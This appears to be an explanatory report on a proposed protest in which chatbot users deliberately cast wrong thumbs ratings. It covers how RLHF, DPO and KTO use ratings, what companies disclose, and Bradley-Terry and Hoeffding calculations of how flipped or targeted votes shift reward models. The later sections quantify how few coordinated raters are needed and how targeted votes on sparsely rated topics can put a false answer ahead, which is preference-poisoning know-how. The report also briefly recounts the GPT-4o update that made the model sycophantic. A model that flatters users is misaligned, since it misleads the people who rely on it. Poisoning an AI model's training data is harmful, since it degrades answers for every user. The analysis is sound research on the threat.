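# Deliberately wrong feedback to AI chatbots as protest: effects on training and costs

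## The proposal, and how a rating can reach a model

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users rate each answer, usually with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The companies that make the chatbots collect these ratings and can use them to train later models. Some opponents of these companies propose that users deliberately cast *wrong votes*, rating answers they think are good as bad and answers they think are bad as good.

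The proposal rests on two claims. The training claim is that wrong votes spoil the data and make models trained on it worse. The cost claim is that wrong votes make the service more expensive to run. Either could be true without the other. A company might pay people to find and discard every wrong vote, or it might train on all of them at no extra expense.

In *undirected wrong voting*, protesters vote wrongly on whatever answers come up, hoping to make the model worse in general. In *targeted voting*, a group agrees on one false or harmful answer and all vote for it. People who talk about "poisoning" often don't distinguish the two, but getting a model to repeat one wrong date is much easier than making it worse at everything, so an experiment on targeted voting provides little evidence about undirected voting.

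### The protests it grew up beside

Opponents of the large AI companies have many other tactics. The *AI Resist List*, a catalogue of such movements, sorts them by nine "pillars" that support the industry, including labour, data centres, policy and data. Most protest aimed at data targets the text and images that companies scrape from the web. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described this in August 2026 as a growing online movement whose members want to feed future models bad material until the products become too frustrating to trust.

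Artists were early users of tools for this kind of resistance. In 2023 researchers at the University of Chicago developed Glaze and Nightshade, programs that alter a picture slightly so that image models have trouble imitating it or learning from it. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, doubts that such tools are effective as resistance. A determined copyist can often get round the protection by something as simple as resizing the image, and every artist has to know about the tool and apply it. He argues that an effective attack would have to be universal and stop AI from being useful for at least some critical purposes.

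In January 2026 a project called Poison Fountain attempted something on that scale. It gives website owners links to an endless supply of code containing logic errors, to hide in their pages so that web crawlers (the programs that gather text for training) will collect the code. The project's website cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and states that the project aims to damage machine intelligence. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the members work for major US AI companies, though this rests on one source who spoke to *The Register*.

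A Reddit group on the same theme, r/poison, also opened that January and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Reddit's spokesperson calls it r/poisonai and says the company has left it alone because it is clearly satire. AdNews also reports that a coordinated wave of posts made DuckDuckGo's AI search summary falsely state that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

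That episode probably involved no training. AI search summaries look up current web pages and condense them, so a false page can appear in an answer without any change to the underlying model. Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, discusses a case from February 2026 in which a BBC journalist posted an invented hot-dog-eating championship on his own site, with himself as champion, and chatbots were repeating it within about a day. No company trains and releases a new model that fast, so the chatbots probably found the page through search. A thumbs-down can't affect answers this way because it doesn't appear in search results. It can only have an effect through training or through a decision by the company's staff.

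"Mess AI" is an argument for deliberately spoiling AI training data. It holds that campaigns for a pause in AI development are failing because a pause needs almost everyone to cooperate, whereas anyone can produce bad data alone. The bad data would barely affect ordinary chatbots. It is meant to disrupt autonomous agents, which work through millions of steps without supervision and would eventually reach something they had learned wrongly. The argument has some merit, since an error chance of one in a million per step gives a 63% chance of at least one error over a million steps. But it treats every error as fatal, and an agent that tests its work and tries again can recover from many errors.

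The case for Mess AI includes a long list of admitted drawbacks. Companies can filter their data or train only on old text, though that leaves them less of it and a careful saboteur can fake a date. A superintelligence built on something other than language models would be less affected. Anyone can start the sabotage, even if most of the people involved think it's a mistake, and nobody can then call it off, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Worst, bad data lowers the odds of getting an AI with reliably good aims. It could blur the record of what people want, and so raise the risk of futures that contain suffering on a vast scale. This drawback applies more to ratings than to web text, since a rating is only a record of what somebody wants. The plan's proponent concedes at the end that it isn't very good, but knows of none better.

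### From web text to ratings

The objections to Poison Fountain suggest one reason to switch from poisoning web pages to giving wrong ratings. In the Hacker News thread *Poison Fountain*, which atomic128 opened, anonymous commenters said that the big companies have whole divisions for data quality, and that most of the recent gains come from *post-training*, which turns a model that has learned from text into a usable assistant. If so, poisoned web pages mostly affect the wrong stage. Post-training would be the better target, and ratings are one of the few parts of it that the public can influence.

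Another comment in the same thread weakens this argument. Companies can improve coding and reasoning through machine-driven training, which scores a model's output with an automatic check, such as whether software passes its tests. This score, called a *verifiable reward*, doesn't depend on users' opinions. The shift towards post-training therefore strengthens the case for targeting ratings only to the extent that the post-training relies on human judgement.

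Security researchers seem to have written about deliberately wrong ratings before any protester did. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) credits work from 2023 with showing that an attacker can do damage by changing people's recorded preferences without changing the underlying text. The attacker in this literature is often a paid rater. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an attack named RankPoison, in which a malicious annotator flips labels to make a model's answers longer. In February 2024, Wu, Wang and colleagues observed in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that people often give this kind of feedback anonymously, and that no gold standard exists for checking a subjective preference. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for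 User Feedback*, from November 2024, uses the term "feedback data poisoning" for users rating strategically to encourage harmful behaviour.

All of these works treat the idea as a threat. There is little record of it outside research. In November 2025, an anonymous reply in a forum thread called *Data Poisoning?* gave the example of users who keep marking wrong outputs as "helpful". It called the danger realistic, especially where a system "retrains regularly and blindly trusts user input". This is one person's opinion, but the condition is sensible. For now the protest is only a proposal, as no organised campaign of deliberately wrong ratings against a chatbot seems to have left a public record. Individuals may well be doing it, but outsiders can't see their ratings.

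### How training on human judgement works

A language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. At this stage it can continue any document but makes a poor assistant, since it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

Suppose a user asks how many days February will have in 2100. Answer A is 28, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Answer B is 29, because 2100 is divisible by 4. B is wrong, but it reads as smoothly as A, and the same mistake is common on the web.

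Post-training usually begins with imitation. People write good answers, like A, and the model trains on these *supervised examples* until it produces similar ones. In the months before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI hired hundreds of people to show an early version how to respond to particular questions, rate its responses and correct its mistakes (University of Nebraska Medical Center, 2023).

Writing answers is slow, and comparing them is much quicker. So the company has the model produce both A and B, and a person marks which is better. The prompt, the two answers and the label together make a *preference pair*. With enough pairs the company can train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict human judgements and score answers that nobody has looked at. In the standard version, the gap between two scores gives the predicted chance that a person will prefer A to B:

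$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 for A gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

If the reward model already scores A ahead of B by 2, it gives B a 12% chance of being preferred. An honest vote for A confirms that prediction and barely changes the scores. A wrong vote for B narrows the gap, and changes the scores about seven times as much. But a single wrong vote is less powerful than this suggests, because as the gap narrows, each honest vote has more effect and each wrong vote has less, and the scores settle where the two balance.

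The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting version usually keeps it from producing nonsense that happens to score highly. The whole procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. A label therefore affects the finished assistant only indirectly, through the reward model. A vote on the February question also changes the scores of other answers, perhaps all those about calendars, while thousands of honest labels on similar questions counteract the change.

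*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), one of two later methods that shorten this process, uses the same preference pairs without a reward model. It adjusts the language model directly, making A more likely relative to B than it was in a frozen copy of the model from before this training. A flipped label therefore affects the assistant directly.

Standard RLHF and DPO both need pairs of answers, but a thumbs-down applies to only one answer and doesn't record what a better one would have looked like. *Kahneman-Tversky optimization*, or KTO, can use such ratings because it trains on single answers marked good or bad, making the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. It is named after two psychologists whose theory of how people weigh gains and losses shapes the size of each adjustment. If a user gives answer B a thumbs-up, KTO can use that rating without a second answer to compare.

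### Where a rating can enter

A rating can reach a model most directly as a training label. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, studied ChatGPT's feedback buttons as they stood in May 2023. Besides the thumbs, the interface asked users who had requested a second answer whether it was better than, worse than or the same as the first. Choosing better or worse produced a ready-made preference pair. They also report that OpenAI used feedback on non-factual ChatGPT answers to train the reward models that made GPT-4 less prone than GPT-3.5 to invent things. OpenAI added further comparisons labelled for the purpose, so other people's labels on similar material could have offset a wrong vote. Thumbs ratings were also among the training signals for the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

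Companies can also use ratings to choose between existing models. In an *A/B test*, a company gives some users a new model and compares their reactions, which may include the share of thumbs-up, with those of everyone else. The votes don't change either model, but they may affect which one the company releases. Nick Vincent's *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution*, a March 2026 essay on how the public can use its data as leverage, suggests that data for evaluating models may give more leverage than training data in the short term. Undirected wrong voting looks less promising, because a company that assigns users to the two models at random will get roughly the same proportion of wrong voters in each group. Their votes make a difference between the models harder to detect, so the company needs more users or more time, but they don't favour the worse model unless wrong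 voters outnumber honest ones.

Third, staff can use ratings to choose which conversations to read. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it said it wanted feedback to help it uncover new risks, and according to Cooper and Zafiroglu it ran a competition for written reports until the end of 2022, with $500 in credits for the winners. Somebody who opens a conversation because of a wrong thumbs-down on answer A loses a few minutes reading a correct answer about leap years, and the model learns nothing from the vote. A wrong thumbs-up on answer B may do slightly more harm, because staff are less likely to read a mistake that users appear to like.

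None of these routes lets users act as a group. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users and analysed the feedback buttons, and concluded that the interface encourages simple, frequent, individual feedback about performance and discourages collective input. Protesters would have to organise somewhere else, and the company would still receive their ratings separately. A thumbs-down meant as a protest against the AI industry looks the same as one from a customer who wanted a shorter email, so the company may never learn of the protest unless the protesters announce it.

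### What each claim needs

For wrong votes to make a model worse through training, all of the following have to happen.

1. The company stores the vote along with the conversation, and is free to train on it.
2. Someone, or some program, selects it for a training set.
3. The training gives it enough weight to matter beside everything else.
4. It survives whatever cleaning the company does to remove errors and abuse.
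5. Together with the other wrong votes, and against the honest ones, it changes how the model behaves.
6. The changed model passes the tests that the company runs before a release.

Selection alone can remove most of the data. In the experiments of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a simulated user judged thousands of conversations in each round. Only the best-rated sixteenth and the worst-rated sixteenth went into training, as thumbs-up and thumbs-down, so the other seven-eighths had no influence. A company with many millions of conversations can be even more selective.

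How much one rating counts depends partly on how many others there are. In Vincent's invented example, one contributor among ten might raise a model's accuracy from 80 to 90 percent, while one among ten million might add a thousandth of a point. He concludes that harming a model's general abilities by collective action is harder than it has ever been, and that small groups have leverage mainly in specialised fields where few people hold the relevant knowledge. He is writing mostly about withholding data or taking it to a competitor, whereas wrong votes add bad data. Dilution still applies to both, and it most weakens undirected wrong voting, because the votes are spread over every subject.

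If wrong votes made a new model visibly worse, release tests could catch the problem before the model reached users. The company could then keep the old model in service and train again without the suspect data. One commenter in the atomic128 thread makes this argument about scraped text, comparing it to rolling back a corrupted database. The company would still lose a training run and some time.

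The claim about costs depends on fewer conditions. The votes have to cause work that the company would not otherwise have done. The company has to absorb the expense rather than limit free use or raise its prices. The total also has to be noticeable beside its *serving cost*, which is what it spends on computing to answer users. Pressing a thumb adds next to nothing, because the model has already written the answer. Any serious expense must come from questions that people ask only to vote on the replies, from staff who sort through misleading ratings, or from the spoiled training run.

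The existing protest most similar to this idea is the tarpit, a trap that feeds web crawlers endless worthless pages. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* quotes a tarpit maker called Aaron, who says a crawler's owners "will have to pay hard cash for" whatever it pulls from his trap. He hopes that enough of this might slow investment in AI or push companies to ask permission before they scrape. When critics complain that he is adding to AI's energy use, he answers that the models will boil the planet with or without him. A tarpit wastes resources by design, whether or not any of the junk ends up in a model. A wrong vote wastes very little unless the voter also generates extra conversations, in which case almost all the waste comes from the conversations.

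The two claims can even conflict. If wrong votes made a chatbot noticeably worse, some users would leave, and the company would lose their subscriptions but also stop paying to answer their questions.

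## What companies disclose about their use of ratings

A wrong vote can affect training only if the company keeps it and is free to train on it. The companies behind the best-known chatbots reserve the right to train on ratings, and most of them extend this to users who have refused to share their other conversations for training. They disclose much less about whether they do train on ratings. Mostly they say "we may use your feedback", which would be true even if they never used it.

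### What the policies permit

When a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, stores the entire conversation for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. The company removes the user's ID before it uses the feedback, and it doesn't combine the feedback with that person's other conversations. It may use the material to assess its service, conduct research, study how people behave or train models. Anthropic doesn't explain there whether anyone checks for insincere ratings before it removes the ID.

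Claude users can opt out of having Anthropic train on their ordinary chats, but the opt-out doesn't seem to cover ratings. Anthropic's notice on model training lists conversations submitted as feedback separately from conversations whose users agreed to training. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), published by Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms, reads the August 2025 privacy policy similarly. It reports that Anthropic may still "process" content from feedback after a user opts out. "Process" is broader than "train", so the policy probably allows training on this feedback, though it doesn't quite say so explicitly.

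OpenAI says in its help page *How your data is used to improve model performance* that people who have opted out of training can still give a thumbs up or thumbs down, but that if they do, the company may train on the whole conversation.

When Gemini's Keep Activity setting is off, Google doesn't train its models on a user's new chats unless the user sends feedback. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google then collects the last 24 hours of the user's chats, including any files in them, along with the rated exchange. Trained reviewers look at this material, and Google keeps it for up to three years, detached from the user's account, to improve its products and machine-learning technology. A reviewer may therefore see a deliberately wrong rating together with the answer it was given to.

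xAI makes the chatbot Grok. In its answers to common consumer questions, xAI (2025) warns that it may train on feedback even from people who have opted out. A privacy addendum for European users is more direct and drops the "may": there xAI (2025) lists feedback among the data that it processes to train and improve its models. But the company has also kept its freedom to do nothing. Under an April 2026 version of xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), since replaced, users gave up all rights in their feedback, while xAI was "not required to use any Feedback".

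Meta's statements are broader. On a page about businesses that use its AI to answer customers, Meta says it may use those customers' feedback and messages to improve its AI. Meta also includes people's interactions with its AI features in a description of its training data. Naidu (2025) reports in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook's December 2025 privacy policy counts feedback to the AI as one of those interactions. It is unclear how Meta treats ratings from people who have objected to training.

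Companies usually don't train on any data from business accounts by default. OpenAI applies this default to ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, the service through which developers build on its models. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* explains that the Playground, a part of the API for trying out models, shows a thumbs-down button only if an owner of the customer's organisation has switched on feedback sharing. OpenAI doesn't state there whether it makes an exception to the default for ratings given in ChatGPT Business.

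The business edition of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company doesn't normally train on work conversations, but may train on one if an employee rates it with a thumbs up or down. Owners of Team and Enterprise plans can turn off the rating buttons. xAI says that it doesn't use business customers' content to improve its models, and Google warns that work and school accounts may have different terms. Most ratings used in training therefore probably come from personal accounts.

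Because of the override, a protester who has opted out of training and then casts a wrong vote gives the company a conversation that it couldn't otherwise have trained on. The question and answer are still genuine. If a user gives a thumbs-down to a correct explanation of leap years, the company can discard the rating, keep the conversation and pay someone to label it properly. Whether companies do this is unknown, but nothing in these policies requires them to use a conversation and its rating together.

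### Evidence of actual use

The best evidence that thumbs ratings have trained a major chatbot is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains a GPT-4o update that the company had just withdrawn for being too sycophantic. The update included an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI called this signal often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, an assumption that deliberately wrong votes would undermine. OpenAI's word "additional" suggests that recent updates hadn't used the ratings in quite this way, although the company had used some user feedback to train GPT-4.

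OpenAI also described how it ordinarily updated ChatGPT. It used the usual sequence of imitation and then reinforcement learning. People and existing models wrote the examples to imitate, and several reward signals scored each answer during reinforcement learning. The signals reflect, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The signals have different weights, which OpenAI didn't publish, so nobody outside the company can tell how much user approval counts.

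ChatGPT received five major updates of this kind in the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. Each combined many small changes, which staff often tested separately first. Months might therefore pass before any training used a vote. A change that relied on damaged ratings could also fail when staff tested it alone or when they tested the combined model.

OpenAI also uses ratings shortly before release. It first tests a candidate model on sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. Experts also talk to the model, and safety tests can block it. If it still looks like an improvement, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares thumbs ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good. If it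 has kept that promise, good ratings can no longer override a serious objection from staff.

There is less evidence about newer models. European Union law requires companies to publish a summary of the data used to train their general-purpose models, and they must disclose on the official form whether they trained on interactions with users, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI answered "no" for interactions with the model itself and "yes" for interactions with its other products. The "no" is unsurprising, since the form is dated 2 September 2026, a day before the model entered the EU market. The "yes" is stronger evidence than a line in a privacy policy because it reports something that OpenAI did. But it covers user data in general, and OpenAI doesn't mention ratings on the form, so it could have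 trained GPT-6 Astra on people's chats without using their ratings.

Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reports on a study of privacy policies, which found that six leading US companies use what users type to train their models. The finding doesn't show that the companies also train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Other disclosure rules haven't filled the gap. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists users, human trainers, researchers and model-generated (synthetic) data as sources but doesn't give how much each contributes. PYMNTS, a trade publication, found Anthropic's filing under the same law similarly general. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) graded 38 of the EU summaries. The average was mostly a C for transparency and between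 C- and D for usefulness.

Companies are disclosing less by at least one measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual scoring of AI developers by outside researchers, gives companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Training data is one of the areas where companies are most secretive. The *xAI Transparency Report*, by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives xAI zero on all twenty questions about data.

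Companies don't disclose how many ratings go into training, how much weight those ratings get, or what rules they use to discard suspicious ones. Anyone who gives a confident figure for the effect of protesters' wrong votes on a commercial chatbot has to assume all three.

### What else trains a model

The most direct alternative to user ratings is feedback from people the company pays. Anthropic says that in post-training, the model writes several answers to a prompt and human reviewers evaluate them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that it hires workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Preference selection produces preference pairs, so Anthropic has a source of them that doesn't depend on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in its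 app.

Other companies buy similar work. Google uses human reviewers, some of them employed by outside contractors, to check Gemini chats. They judge whether answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had experienced professionals create examples of the knowledge work they do in their jobs. An answer written by an expert is probably more useful for training than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because it contains what the model should have written.

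Protesters can't easily influence this material. The company chooses the workers, can give them written instructions and can have several people judge the same answer. Someone could take such a job to sabotage it, and much of the security research considers that case, but a crowd of ordinary users can't outvote the paid staff. It is unclear how large an advantage this gives the companies. Anthropic told the Stanford researchers that its human-made data comes from internal teams and various outside vendors, but withheld further details as proprietary.

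A second alternative to user ratings is a written set of principles that an AI model applies. Anthropic developed one such method, *Constitutional AI*, in 2022. In the original version, a model received two answers and a principle, such as a preference for the less harmful answer, and picked the answer that fitted the principle better. Those choices replaced human labels about harm in training a reward model. A company can produce many such labels at little expense and without user input.

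Anthropic still names Constitutional AI as one of its techniques, but it doesn't describe the AI judges or say how much of the training depends on them. OpenAI takes the Model Spec into account when it scores answers, but it doesn't say whether people or models decide which answers comply. Neither company discloses how much weight its principles have in training.

These documents reveal least about the third alternative, verifiable rewards. A program can score an answer to the question about February 2100 by comparing the final number with 28, but somebody has to supply that number beforehand, just as somebody has to write the tests for a piece of software. OpenAI lists correctness among its considerations but doesn't explain how it measures it. It very likely uses automatic checks for mathematics and code, where they are the obvious method, but its account doesn't establish that.

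OpenAI generated some of GPT-6 Astra's training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and used specialised models to write examples for tasks such as reasoning, coding and safety. This synthetic data is another large source that users don't control, but ratings can still indirectly affect a new model through it. If users' votes had made GPT-5.6 chattier, for instance, some of that chattiness could have passed into the examples it wrote for GPT-6 Astra. How much would remain depends on how OpenAI selects the examples, which it doesn't disclose.

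### Which abilities are most exposed

If companies use other signals to judge correctness in mathematics and code, deliberately wrong ratings are more likely to affect a model's tone, helpfulness and refusals than its skill at tasks with checkable answers. This is an inference from how the training works, and no company has confirmed it.

A simplified score shows the reasoning. Suppose that training combines only two signals, an automatic check $C$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and predicted user approval $U$, which runs from 0 to 1:

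$$\text{score} = w_C\,C + w_U\,U$$

The weights $w_C$ and $w_U$ set how much each signal counts. In the February example, answer A (28 days) passes the check and answer B (29 days) fails it. B gets the higher score only if

$$w_U\,(U_B - U_A) > w_C$$

Wrong votes can raise $U_B$ and lower $U_A$, but the gap between them cannot exceed 1. Wrong votes could therefore put B ahead only if the check has less weight than user approval and the campaign is big enough.

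If the prompt instead asks for a letter of condolence, no program can check whether one letter is kinder than another, so $C$ drops out and even a small change in $U$ can reverse the order. Real training has more signals than this, and a company may use different ones for different prompts. Scores from paid reviewers and AI judges could outweigh the users' votes. But these scores also rest on judgement and may be nearly equal for two decent letters, whereas the check on the February question always favours A.

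Refusals fall somewhere between the two. Whether a chatbot should decline a borderline request is a matter of judgement, so votes could influence it. However, OpenAI considers safety separately from user approval and runs safety tests that can stop a release. Those tests mostly concern harm that a malicious user could do, so they would be better at catching a model that helps with dangerous requests than one that too readily refuses harmless ones. If wrong votes affected refusals at all, the released model would more likely be too cautious than too permissive.

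Factual accuracy is also less well protected from wrong votes than mathematics is. A question about a minor historical figure has a right answer, but the company may have no answer key and may have to rely on human or AI judgement. Even in code and mathematics, automatic tests cover only part of what users care about. A program can pass every test and still be unreadable, and a muddled explanation can end in the correct number. Wrong votes could make a model worse at explaining its work without changing its test scores.

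The GPT-4o update fits this pattern. The updated model generally did well on OpenAI's test sets, which include mathematics and coding, even though it had become noticeably more flattering. The case is only weak support for the inference, because the ratings behind the update were presumably mostly sincere and OpenAI had changed several other things at the same time.

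## What the mathematics of wrong votes predicts

Outsiders can't calculate what a protest would do to a particular chatbot, because companies keep the necessary figures secret. Simple models can still show how the damage depends on the share of wrong votes. They predict that a small share, spread over every subject, slows learning but leaves the better answer ahead. A small group can put the worse answer ahead only where few other people vote.

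### How wrong votes shrink the margin

Reward models use a logistic formula, the *Bradley-Terry model*, to turn the gap between two answers' scores into the chance $p$ that a person prefers answer A to answer B. If A scores 1.1 higher than B, $p$ is 0.75.

Now suppose that a share $s$ of all votes are wrong votes. Votes for A then come from honest voters who prefer A and from protesters who prefer B, so the share of votes for A is

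$$q = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p) = s + (1-2s)\,p$$

With $p = 0.75$, A gets 74.5% of the votes when $s$ is 1% and 70% when $s$ is 10%, so it still wins, but by a smaller margin. A quarter of the protesters help A, because they prefer B but vote against their preference. A's share of the votes exceeds one half by $(1-2s)(p-\tfrac{1}{2})$, so the order reverses only when $s$ is above 50%, however close the two answers are.

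Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *ROPO* that the best fit under DPO reproduces these shifted probabilities, assuming that flips strike all pairs at random and at the same rate. DPO therefore doesn't average out the wrong votes. The shift is largest where people agree most, and zero where they are evenly split. If 99% of people prefer A, a 10% share of wrong votes cuts A's support to 89% and its lead in reward from 4.6 to 2.1, so the model underestimates how much worse the other answer is.

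In theory, RLHF multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If $\beta$ is 1 and $p$ is 0.75, honest votes triple the odds of A over B, while votes that are 10% wrong multiply them by 2.3. The model still moves in the right direction, but less far. The effect of undirected wrong voting below 50% is therefore closer to training the model too little than to training it to be bad. The company could lower $\beta$ to compensate, but only roughly, because wrong votes shrink some reward gaps much more than others.

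The company also needs more votes to find out which answer people prefer. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often a random sample misleads, gives a sufficient number of votes for a chance of error no greater than $\delta$:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,(1-2s)^2\,(p-\tfrac{1}{2})^2}$$

For $p = 0.75$ and a 5% chance of error, 24 honest votes are enough. The number rises to 25 at $s$ = 1%, 38 at 10% and 600 at 40%. The inequality overstates all of these counts, so the factor $1/(1-2s)^2$ is more useful. It means that about 4% more votes are needed at 1% and 56% more at 10%.

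*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) found the same penalty for a whole language model, though a mathematically simplified one. Its upper limit on the model's error grows by a factor of $1/(1-2s)$. Because error falls with the square root of the amount of data, cancelling that increase takes $1/(1-2s)^2$ times as much data. The result applies to a corrected version of DPO that subtracts the expected contribution of flipped labels. In the simple example, the correction is $(q-s)/(1-2s)$, which turns the observed 70% back into 75%. It requires an estimate of $s$, which a company could get by trying several values and checking which works best on held-back data.

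Companies already deal with many mistaken labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, puts the usual error rate in human preference labels at 5% to 20%, and Liang and colleagues cite studies that report 20% to 40%. If 20% of labels are already mistaken, the error rate rises to 20.6% when 1% of votes are deliberately wrong, and to 26% when 10% are. The company still needs 4% more votes in the first case and 56% more in the second, because the effects of the two kinds of error multiply.

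A developer could also try to find and discard the flipped labels. The usual method looks for labels that differ sharply from a partly trained model's predictions, and it works best on clear-cut questions. If 10% of labels are wrong and three-quarters of people prefer the better answer, Liang and colleagues' formula requires the model's predictions to be within 20 percentage points of their final values. If 30% are wrong and people prefer the better answer by only 60 to 40, the predictions have to be within 4 points, which is hard to achieve in the middle of training.

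### Few people rate

$s$ is a share of ratings, not of users, and most answers never get a rating. A protest that needs 10% of the votes could therefore reach that share with one supporter among every thousand users, if those supporters rate answers far more often than other users do.

If all users receive the same number of answers, honest users rate 1% of theirs, and one user in 1,000 votes wrongly on every answer, then a million answers produce 1,000 wrong votes and 9,990 honest ones. The protesters are 0.1% of users but cast about 9% of the votes, and the company needs about 49% more votes to compensate. If one user in 100 did this, there would be about as many wrong votes as honest ones, and the ratings would contain almost no information.

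The 1% is an assumption, and no major chatbot company seems to have published its own figure for thumbs ratings. The nearest recent measurement comes from *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), which found that 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google rated 0.6% of turns. Rates were much higher on Meta's experimental public chatbot in 2022. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), visitors liked 4% of the larger model's turns and disliked another 3%. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) gives a combined rate of about 4.8% for conversations with the same chatbot between August and November 2022. People trying out a research demo are probably more willing to give feedback than people using a chatbot for a task such as writing an email.

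In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a much lower rate for hearts, which users of the Meta AI assistant put on about 0.1% of its messages. Hearts are only positive, so the formula for reversed votes doesn't apply. But if one user in 1,000 put a heart on every message, those users would supply about half of all hearts.

| Product | Answers rated | Wrong-vote share if 1 user in 1,000 votes wrongly on every answer |
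|---|---|---|
| Meta's 2022 chatbot, larger model (*BlenderBot 3*) | 7% | 1.4% |
| The same chatbot, August to November 2022 (*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*) | 4.8% | 2% |
| Assumed rate | 1% | 9% |
| Google's internal coding assistant (Nam and colleagues) | 0.6% | 14% |

In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, however, just over half of the roughly 400 people who had used ChatGPT's thumbs said they did so at least half the times they used the chatbot. But people's memories of their own habits are unreliable, and someone who rates one answer in a long session still leaves most of them unrated. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs ratings of Claude, doesn't give the share of answers that users rate, but it warns that the people who rate are self-selected and that the conversations they rate may be unusual.

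So the protesters are right that low rating rates multiply their influence, but they would still need a lot of people. For a chatbot with 500 million users, one in 1,000 is half a million people, and each would have to rate every answer they get. If the 46,000 followers of r/poison rated every answer wrongly, the wrong-vote share would be about 0.9% under the 1% assumption, and A's support in the example would fall from 75% to about 74.5%.

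A rare signal can still get a lot of weight in training. Han and colleagues built a reward model from a million examples and raised the share of examples with hearts from 0.1% to 10%. They also kept adversarial examples in the data, after light filtering had barely helped with a related problem. When they trained the language model, they gave the heart-based reward a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness as judged by paid annotators and 0.3 for safety.

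The protesters' advantage comes from rating far more often than other people. A company can remove most of it by giving every account equal total weight, so that someone who rates 500 answers counts no more than someone who rates one. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* found that 31% of users gave at least one rating. If that held for a commercial chatbot, equal weighting would cut the wrong-vote share from 9% to 0.3%. If only 5% of honest users rated answers, the share would be about 2%.

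Equal weighting also discounts ratings from honest people who rate often, and it assumes that each account belongs to a different person. The company must apply it while it still knows which account each rating came from. Anthropic removes user IDs before it uses feedback, so it would have to weight the ratings before removing the IDs. It is unknown whether any company weights ratings this way.

### Votes for one chosen answer

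Targeted votes all go to the same answer instead of reversing each voter's judgement. If a share $t$ of the votes on a question are targeted at B, A's support falls from $p$ to $(1-t)p$. With $p = 0.75$, B takes the lead once $t$ passes one third, compared with one half for undirected votes.

The larger difference is that $t$ is a share of the ratings on one topic when wrong votes are targeted, but a share of all ratings in the training set when they are undirected. Suppose a company has ten million ratings, only 20 of them about a minor historical figure, and honest users prefer the true answer by 15 to 5. Eleven targeted votes put the false answer ahead by 16 to 15. Undirected wrong voters would need to cast more than half of all the ratings to expect the same result. A real reward model also learns from similar questions, so eleven votes might not be enough, but the honest votes about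 everything else provide little protection.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, studied this weakness in systems where people vote on far more items than anyone can review. A single malicious voter can set the score of an item that no honest person has rated, and taking the median doesn't help because there are no other votes. They propose limiting how far one person can move any score. In one of their methods, every score starts at zero and each voter can move it by at most a fixed amount, such as 0.1, so a lone voter who submits a score of one million moves it only to 0.1. But it also takes ten honest voters who agree on a score of 1 to reach it, so the system learns slowly about obscure subjects.

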